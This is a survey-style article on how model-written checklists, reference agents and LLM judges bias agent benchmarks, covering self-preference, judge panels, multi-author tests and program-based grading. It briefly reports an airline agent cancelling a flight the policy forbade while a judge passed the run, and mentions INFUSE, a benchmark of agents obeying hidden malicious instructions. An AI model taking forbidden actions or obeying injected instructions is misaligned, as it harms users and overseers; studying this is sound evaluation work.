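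In a published example from DynamicMCPBench, the user wants to compare the "financial health and recent performance" of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and asks for the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings, and a year of price history. The reference agent also fetched yearly balance sheets and income statements, and both became checklist requirements. The evaluated agent's final message must also contain the words "fundamentals" and "balance sheet". The phrase "financial health" gives these additions some support, but an agent that delivered only the three items the user listed would fail.

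Kamiński and colleagues found no unnecessary requirements among those that a successful call supported. But they did the audit themselves and knew where the requirements came from. For a request like this one, whether a requirement is necessary also depends on how the reader interprets "financial health".

A checklist author can add its own preferences as requirements even without a trajectory. One user in the RubricBench data asked for Java code to translate any SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The generated checklist required a particular library and design pattern that the user had not mentioned. The experts' checklist required the answer to state that covering every case is unrealistic. The judge using the generated checklist therefore rejected an honest partial solution and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything.

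### Do better scores mean better work?

Missing items and unnecessary items both weaken the link between an agent's score and the quality of its work. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this link on 105 medical questions from HealthBench, which has checklist items written by experts. Three models wrote their own checklists from the questions alone. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible to make it pass every item on the generated checklist. The researchers measured how the edit changed the answer's result on the experts' checklist.

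Let *E* be the number of expert items that the answers pass. The transfer from the generated checklist to the experts' is the net number of items gained, divided by the number that the answers could have gained:

$$Q^{+} = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}}{E_{\text{total}} - E_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if the answers pass 12 of 20 expert items before the edit and 14 after it, the transfer is 2/8, or 25%. The researchers also edited the answers to fail every generated item. In that case, the transfer is the share of previously passed expert items that the answers then failed.

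Answers that the model edited to fail the generated checklist lost 55 to 70% of the expert items they had passed. But editing answers to pass the checklist produced a statistically significant gain only when Claude Opus 5 had written the checklist, and the answers then met 11% of the expert items they had been missing.

Editing for one item at a time gave similar results. When the model edited an answer to pass a generated item it had failed, the answer passed at least one more expert item in 13 to 18% of cases. When the model edited an answer to fail a generated item it had passed, the answer also lost at least one expert item in 43 to 53% of cases.

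A generated checklist may therefore identify poor work well but be little help in determining which of two good agents is better. This is a problem for a leaderboard because its readers care most about differences between the best models.

These results come from medical answers and may differ for agents' runs. The pattern held for most of the other models whose answers Skalnes and colleagues tried, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. Perfect transfer is also unrealistic, since two experts would probably write somewhat different checklists.

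### When the judge sees the reference answer

Some benchmarks show the judge a reference answer, which gives the reference agent another way to influence the scores. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six judge models 1,056 pairs of answers and asked them to score each answer. A reference answer raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

The researchers then had a model rewrite the worse answer in each pair to resemble the reference without changing the answer's meaning. On these altered pairs, all six judges were less accurate with the reference than without it, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 64.3% without the reference to 59.8% with it.

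The effect was larger on some harder tasks. In one, judges had to find the error in a solution to an olympiad mathematics problem. After a rewrite that moved the solution closer to the reference, the judge QwQ-32B missed 47% of the errors it had previously found. Without a rewrite, it missed 11%.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and an ordinary answer is unlikely to resemble the reference as closely as one that a model has rewritten to match it. The experiments measured how much judges over-reward resemblance, but they did not directly measure a second problem the paper describes, in which judges penalize correct solutions that differ from the reference. Either error would help a model that naturally works like the reference agent, such as a sibling or a model trained on its outputs. Checklist grading has an advantage here, because a judge that sees only the checklist and the tested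 agent's run cannot compare that run with the reference.

### Running two agents at the same time

In LiveMCP-101, by contrast, Yin and colleagues run the reference agent at the same time as the tested agent. The tasks depend on live data such as search results and apartment listings, so a stored answer would soon be out of date. The reference agent, GPT-4.1, follows the prepared plan, while the tested agent works from the request alone. A judge compares their results on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

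The tested agent can reach the result by any route, and it sees nearly the same data as the reference agent. The judge also rates the tested agent's trajectory, but that rating does not affect the success rate. On a sample of 30 tasks, the judge's ratings closely matched those of human experts, with agreement scores above 0.85 for results and 0.78 for trajectories, where 1 is perfect agreement.

However, nobody can repeat a test exactly, because the data will have changed. The agent's result must still match the plan's result, so a mistake in the plan, like the YouTube search, counts against an agent that follows the request correctly.

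LiveMCP-101 also does not keep the grader separate from the tested models. GPT-4.1 is the reference agent, the judge and one of the tested models. OpenAI's o3 drafted the requests and plans and was also tested. The success rates do not show whether either model benefited. GPT-5 led with 58.4%, o3 came second with 46.5% and GPT-4.1 came ninth with 35.6%. Yin and colleagues rescored six models with judges from three companies and found that the scores were highly correlated. This is reassuring about the judge but not about the plans, which all three judges relied on. Future builders could keep the same design and avoid the overlap by using models outside the test for these roles.

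### Scoring effects instead of steps

DynamicMCPBench tries to let agents depart from the reference agent's route by scoring the effects of a run and ignoring the path. In the stock comparison, the agent has to obtain a year of prices but can use either of two tools, at any point in the run. Across the benchmark, 15.5% of the 4,651 requirements that involve a tool accept more than one tool.

But the main comparison replays recorded responses instead of using live tools, with good reason. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on the live servers, only 33% of the completed calls returned the same result as before.

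Replay brings back much of the dependence on the reference route. An agent can change the order of its calls, but calls that the reference run didn't make usually fail, and an alternative on the approved list works only if the reference run used it. The benchmark also has a live mode without this restriction, but a model's score in that mode depends on the day of the test.

The reference runs also had faults in 104 of the 750 tasks, where the reference agent's trajectory did not meet all the requirements that a model had derived from it. Removing these tasks raised every tested model's score by about six points and did not change the models' ranking.

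It is less clear whether the strict scoring affects how the models rank. Kamiński and colleagues had people check the verdicts for only one model, so they cannot tell whether the wrong fail verdicts lower every model's score equally, or only the scores of models that take different routes from the reference agents.

### Writing the checklist without a run

Builders can avoid using a reference agent by writing the checklist before any agent has attempted the task. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) did this for 120 conversations with voice agents, such as interviews and negotiations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 688 yes-or-no items from the scenarios and the other speaker's scripted lines, then froze the items before scoring. The items had to be factual, and Sonnet's instructions ruled out questions about tone or style.

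The method works here because the script is the same for every agent, so its author knows in advance what an agent will hear, including when the other speaker will interrupt. In most agent benchmarks, what happens next depends on what the agent does, so nobody can write such a script. The fixed lines also make the conversations less realistic, because the other speaker cannot react to the agent. Li and Shi acknowledge that their checklists miss some of what makes a conversation good, such as graceful timing and recovery from misunderstandings.

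Without a reference agent, the checklist author's own tendencies can still affect the items. Li and Shi disclose that the checklist author, one of the two judges, and the teacher of the model that completed the most items were all Claude models. They argue that factual items leave little room for one model family's preferences, and they report that the Claude and Gemini judges agreed on 87.9% of verdicts. But both judges applied the same Claude-written items, so their agreement is evidence only about the judges. The winning model was also trained to state every important point explicitly, which would probably raise its score on any checklist of this kind. The overlap may therefore have made little difference, but testing this would require a second set of checklists written by another model family.

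Grounded Checklist Partial Credit applies the same idea to agents that work with files and commands, using 713 items for 87 tasks. Qin and colleagues gave the checklist author only the instructions and official tests, and withheld even the reference solutions so that the items would not favor one way of doing the task. But about 82% of the items correspond to an official test. If a test accepts only one of several valid methods, the checklist can inherit that restriction from the test's writer.

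The judge also evaluates only the log of the run, which may not show whether the final product works. In the spreadsheet run that met all nine requirements, the saved file still failed the official test. The checklist may have lacked a requirement, or the file may not have matched the log. Qin and colleagues add the official result as a tenth item in such cases, which lowers the score from 100% to 90%. This prevents a perfect score for a failed task, but 90% is still generous if the file is unusable.

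Such mismatches are common enough to limit how useful the log-based score is on its own. When one run passed the official test and another failed, the checklist scored the passing run higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge that rated the whole run without a checklist did so 62% of the time. The score is meant to measure partial progress, so it should not match the official result perfectly, but it is a poor substitute for that result.

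This approach would not suit OctoBench, where many rules reach the agent only through the scaffold. Builders could give the author the tool definitions in advance, but they would still need an agent's trajectory to see which system reminders appear and when.

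## Reducing bias when no unrelated model will do

The models that write the best checklists are often the ones readers most want to compare. If one of them writes the checklist, the benchmark builder may have to leave it out of the ranking, along with each new model from the same developer. To keep such a model in the ranking, the builder can have a weaker model write the checklist, or let a tested model help with the grading and limit the bias in other ways.

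### What a weaker author costs

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, measured how much the ability of the model writing the checklist matters. An open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, made 16 attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. For each task, another model explored the project's code and wrote a checklist for the fix, without access to the official tests. GPT-5 graded the 16 patches against the checklist, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. With a better checklist, the chosen patch should pass the official tests more often.

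Picking patches at random would have solved 39.6% of the tasks. Picking a working patch whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%.

| Checklist author | Tasks solved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | about 54% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Meta's Code World Model | about 45% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 43% | 13% |

Some of the difference comes from formatting. Qwen3-32B produced a usable checklist for only 75% of the tasks, and without one the choice of patch was effectively random. But even if it had produced equally helpful checklists for the remaining tasks, its gain would have risen only from 3.4 points to about 4.6, compared with more than 14 for the models whose checklists helped most.

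The weaker author's items were also less reliable. GPT-5 judged 100 items by Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by Qwen3-32B five times each, and its verdict changed at least once on 2% of Sonnet's items and 9% of Qwen's. The human developers' fixes, which all pass the official tests, scored an average of 82% on Sonnet's checklists and 67% on Qwen's. The lower score suggests that more of Qwen's items were wrong or irrelevant.

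The choice of judge mattered much less. Using Sonnet's checklists, 52.6% of tasks were solved with GPT-5-mini as judge and 55.0% with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, a difference within sampling error. A builder with only one first-rate model should therefore probably use it to write the checklists. However, all the judges compared were GPT-5 models, and the experiment measured how well a checklist identifies working patches, not whether it biases scores toward some companies' models.

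The three models that wrote the best checklists come from two companies and did about equally well, so a builder can usually get a strong author by leaving one leading model out of the ranking. Another option is to train a small model to imitate a strong author. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's checklist-writing sessions, and its checklists improved substantially. But the small model would not be independent of Claude, because it may also learn Claude's habits.

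### Panels of judges

Averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces bias in the verdicts but not in the checklist, since all the judges apply the same items. If one of three judges is the evaluated model and adds six points to its own score, the average rises by two. If another judge is a sibling of that model and adds the same six points, the average rises by four. If all three judges are also being evaluated and each favors itself by six points, each gains two points over the models that have no judge on the panel. The order among the three doesn't change, so comparing only their ranks would not reveal the problem.

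A majority vote on each item can reduce bias slightly more than averaging. Suppose one judge wrongly passes 30% of its own model's failures and 17% of other models' failures, while the other two judges wrongly pass 17% of every model's failures. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly passes 11.4% of failures by the first judge's own model and 7.7% of failures by other models. The gap shrinks from 13 percentage points to 3.7.

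Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote among five judges, one from each model family. The table compares each judge's self-preference ratio with the panel's ratio for the same model. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

| Judge's own model | Ratio with that judge alone, LiveCodeBench | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
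| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except Qwen. On IFEval, where the bias was already weaker, no single change was significant.

The remaining 4.18 for GPT-5 is probably not all favoritism. A failed item needs three votes to pass the panel, so at least two judges from other families must have missed the failure too. GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than those of Gemma or Llama. GPT-5 still gets undeserved credit, and a panel cannot remove an error that most of its members share. On items that every tested model had failed, where any pass is an error, the judges agreed more than chance would predict about which ones to pass.

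Pombal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to a mix of families, but their analysis of 2,497 possible panels does not establish this. The analysis predicts members' average self-preference when they judge alone, not the bias of their joint verdict, and that average was higher in panels with more accurate members. The case for accurate judges from different families rests more on reasoning than on this analysis. A biased vote matters less if the other voters are usually right and don't make the same mistakes.

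Apartsin and Aperstein found that enlarging a panel can make it less consistent. Their measure of agreement was 0.70 for two well-matched judges and fell to 0.40 when they added two others. They also gave more weight to judges that agreed with the rest. In a panel with three deliberately broken judges, this raised the correlation with reference scores from 0.126 to 0.228, close to the 0.238 that the panel reached without those judges. But when five bad judges that made the same error joined four good ones, the bad judges got all the weight and the ranking was reversed. Weighting by agreement is therefore risky if judges from different companies share preferences, as they did in Żatuchin's data.

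*INFUSE* (2026), which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read, also provides some evidence from agents' runs. It had three judges mark the same 2,996 trajectories. Compared with the Claude and Gemini judges, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient toward GPT agents than toward others. That is about a tenth of the spread between the tested models, so it would mainly affect the ranking of models with similar scores.

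If enough unrelated judges are available, a builder can keep the related judge out of the scores and use it only as a check. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this for an agent that maintains software documentation. The related judge marked 279 of 1,121 statements as correct, compared with 245 for the panel, but it also marked 164 as incorrect, compared with 57. It gave definite verdicts more often than the panel but did not consistently favor the evaluated model.

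Adding a second judge tests for favoritism only if the evaluated systems differ in their relation to the first judge. In *User as Code* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged seven memory systems for personal agents, then Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 7,700 answers again, and the ranking stayed the same. But Gemini had also written the answers for every system, so a preference for its own writing could have raised all seven scores without changing the ranking.

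### Several authors for one test

Sharing the writing among several models protects the author's role. Yuan and colleagues, who measured the advantage that models have on their own question-and-answer tests, also developed a way to reduce it. It has four steps:

1. **Shared attributes.** Each author lists the topics and other features that the questions could cover. Every author then sees all the lists and merges them into its own, so that its favorite subjects have less influence.
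2. **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen author rewords the questions without changing their meaning, which mixes the writing styles.
3. **Label calibration.** All the authors answer each question. The original author compares their answers and reasoning with its own, and then keeps or corrects its answer key.
4. **Weighting by agreement.** The final test takes more questions from authors whose tests rank the models much as the combined test does.

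For the last step, let *x<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>* be model *i*'s relative score on author *j*'s test and *w<sub>j</sub>* that author's weight. The weights start out equal. The method computes each model's combined score, updates the weights, and repeats until they stop changing:

$$\bar{x}_i = \sum_j w_j\,x_i^{(j)}, \qquad w_j \propto \max\left(0,\ \operatorname{corr}\left(x^{(j)}, \bar{x}\right)\right)$$

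Yuan and colleagues tried the method on three subjects and two ways of generating tests. On average, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between the models' scores on the generated tests and on human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The results for mathematics show what each stage contributed:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
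| One author, no correction | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Steps 1 to 3, authors pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All four steps | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Most of the reduction in bias comes from pooling. The first three steps removed only about a sixth of the bias, although they improved the test in other ways. With three authors, each model faces its own questions only a third of the time. The remaining bias was 0.031 with three authors and 0.008 with seven. The weights made almost no difference with three authors, because three tests are too few to identify an outlier.

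The full method uses about 30% more tokens and leaves some problems unsolved. Models that write questions share a small advantage over tested models that don't. A company with two models among the question writers gets a double share of that advantage. Step 4 also rewards agreement, so it would favor a group of question writers that make the same mistake, just as agreement weighting does for judges.

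Nobody appears to have tested the method on agent checklists, and it does not transfer directly. If three authors write items for the same task and the builder keeps them all, the list contains every author's unnecessary requirements, which is especially harmful when an agent must pass every item. Keeping only items that at least two authors wrote removes many that reflect one author's habits, but it also discards any real requirement that only one author included. It is simpler to give each task one author and spread the tasks among model families, as Kamiński and colleagues did in DynamicMCPBench.

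People can also do much of the writing by revising a model's draft. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 chat models respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted 4,613 checklist items from clinicians' notes. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of them and added 1,731 of their own. Little of the model's wording remained, but its draft still determined the seven categories the items fall into. The method also takes a lot of expert time, and it doesn't address bias from the judges. One of the three judges, Llama 4 Maverick, was also one of the models tested, though it came last.

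CoEval, in which every model takes every role, guards against bias in the verdicts but not in the questions. Apartsin and Aperstein also tried giving more weight to questions on which the models' scores differ most. On 13 models with known accuracy, this raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.88 to 0.94, and to 0.95 when they also weighted the judges. Weighting questions this way could backfire on a checklist shaped by its author's habits. In the earlier invented benchmark with 24 neutral items and six habit items, the habit items would get nearly all the weight.

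### Leaving out one family at a time

In a stricter approach, the builder scores each model using only items and verdicts from unrelated models. This requires several authors as well as several judges, because a single author's own model would have no items left to be scored on.

The main difficulty is that the models are then scored on different tasks. Suppose companies A, B and C each write a third of the tasks, and their models are equally good. Every model solves 40% of A's tasks, 60% of B's and 50% of C's, so on the full set they all score 50%. If the builder leaves each company's tasks out of its own model's score, A's model scores 55%, C's 50% and B's 45%. A's model comes first only because A wrote the hardest tasks and its model's score excludes them.

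One solution is to compare two models only on tasks that neither company wrote. A and B would then tie at 50% on C's tasks. This is fair, but it uses less of the data, and across many pairs the results may not form a consistent ranking. Another is to estimate the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, using only results from tasks by unrelated authors:

$$x_{m,i} = a_m + d_i + e_{m,i}$$

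Here *x<sub>m,i</sub>* is model *m*'s result on task *i*, *a<sub>m</sub>* is the model's ability, *d<sub>i</sub>* is how easy the task is, and *e<sub>m,i</sub>* is everything else. The models are then ranked by *a<sub>m</sub>*. This works if a task that is easy for one model is also relatively easy for the others.

Judges cause the same difficulty because some are stricter than others. In K-Bench, a test of scientific agents by Brueckner and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its rival Claude Opus 5 much lower scores than the other two judges did.

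| Verdicts used | Sol's score | Opus 5's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges for both models | 8.03 | 7.61 | Sol by 0.42 |
| Sol's verdict dropped for Sol only | 8.10 | 7.61 | Sol by 0.49 |
| Sol's verdict dropped for both | 8.10 | 8.22 | Opus 5 by 0.12 |

Stopping Sol from judging itself would have increased its lead, because Sol's strict mark for Opus 5 would still count. A comparison between two models should use only judges unrelated to both.

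No published benchmark appears to leave out both the items and the verdicts of each model's relatives, but some leave out one of them. When Apartsin and Aperstein dropped judges from each model's own company, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of models' outputs, compared the ranks of four models with and without the judge from the same company. It found no sign of self-preference in the ranks, though it notes that this check would miss score changes too small to alter a rank. DynamicMCPBench comes closest to leaving out both. Kamiński and colleagues rescored each model without its own family's tasks, and a program decides the results instead of a judge. But the rescored percentages come from different sets of tasks.

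### Replacing the judge with a program

A program that checks the result or the log cannot favor a model by recognizing its writing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such programs with model judges on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini produced 2,160 conversations in which they could change airline or retail records. Two people labeled 120 of these without seeing any automatic verdict. They judged, among other things, whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone.

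One program compared the final database with the correct one. A much simpler rule was based only on whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. The judges read the conversation and the tool calls.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 | Wrong decisions about changes caught, of 53 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the correct database | 11 | 40 | 9 |
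| Two-fact rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |

In one case, a customer asked to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the run, but both programs failed it.

The simple rule missed 29 wrong decisions. In 25 of them, the agent made a change when one was due but got the content or the timing wrong. Sol caught more of the wrong decisions, but it also marked more correct work as wrong. Giving Sol the policy made it reject most conversations, good or bad. When judging whether the agent had followed the policy overall, none of the evaluators did better than answering "yes" every time.

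All the agents and judges in the study came from OpenAI. The judges' leniency may therefore include some preference for their own model family, but Im could not separate this from general leniency without agents from another company.

Someone also has to write the programs and record whether each task requires a change. If a model makes that record, it can pass on its misreadings, as with any answer key. In the `parse_duration` example, a program could search the log for `pip install`. It would miss `pip3 install`, which usually does the same thing, so an agent that habitually types `pip3` would go undetected.

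Model-written programs can also be less useful than a checklist and a judge. In the SWE-bench experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 wrote both tests and checklists for the same tasks. Choosing patches by the tests solved 49.0% of the tasks, while choosing them by the checklists solved 54.2%. Combining the two did better than either alone. A builder can therefore use programs for items that code can check, such as whether a forbidden command appears in the log, and keep judges for the rest, which limits self-preference to fewer items.

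### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can correct for some of these biases themselves if the builders publish enough detail.

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model, settings and prompt for every role, including task writing and review | Find out which tested models are related to the grader |
| Full trajectories | Have an outside model judge the same runs |
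| Each item's author, source and edit history, and the date the builders froze it | Re-score without one author's items, and check for changes made after scoring |
| Each judge's verdict on each item, including "does not apply" | Re-score without one judge, and measure favoritism |
| Human verdicts on a sample of runs from every model | Check who was right when judges disagreed |

Average scores from each judge are not enough. On OctoBench, they left Sonnet 4.5's high mark for Claude Opus 4.5 unexplained.

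Some researchers already publish most of this. Im released all 2,160 logs, every evaluator's output, the prompts and code, and both annotators' labels from before they resolved disagreements. *INFUSE* comes with software that accepts any judge and reports how lenient each one is toward its own family. Rein and colleagues released results for all 455 panels they considered, so readers can see whether the chosen panel was unusual. A panel that shared no judges with the chosen one produced almost the same ranking (correlation 0.996).

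Builders should also report how the results change with a different panel. When Awuni and colleagues removed one model family from a balanced panel of four judges, between 2.2% and 13.4% of the pairwise results changed, depending on the family. Deciding on these comparisons before seeing any verdicts helps prevent builders from picking the panel that gives the most convenient answer. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026) followed this practice when judges from other families re-marked 64 reports.

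Publishing everything makes it harder to keep the test out of future training data. Rein and colleagues release half of their tasks and keep the other half private. For the private half, a builder could still publish every verdict under an anonymous item number, with the names of the item's author and the judge. Others could then recompute the scores without a particular author's items or a particular judge's verdicts, though they would need the item text and the trajectories to judge the runs again.
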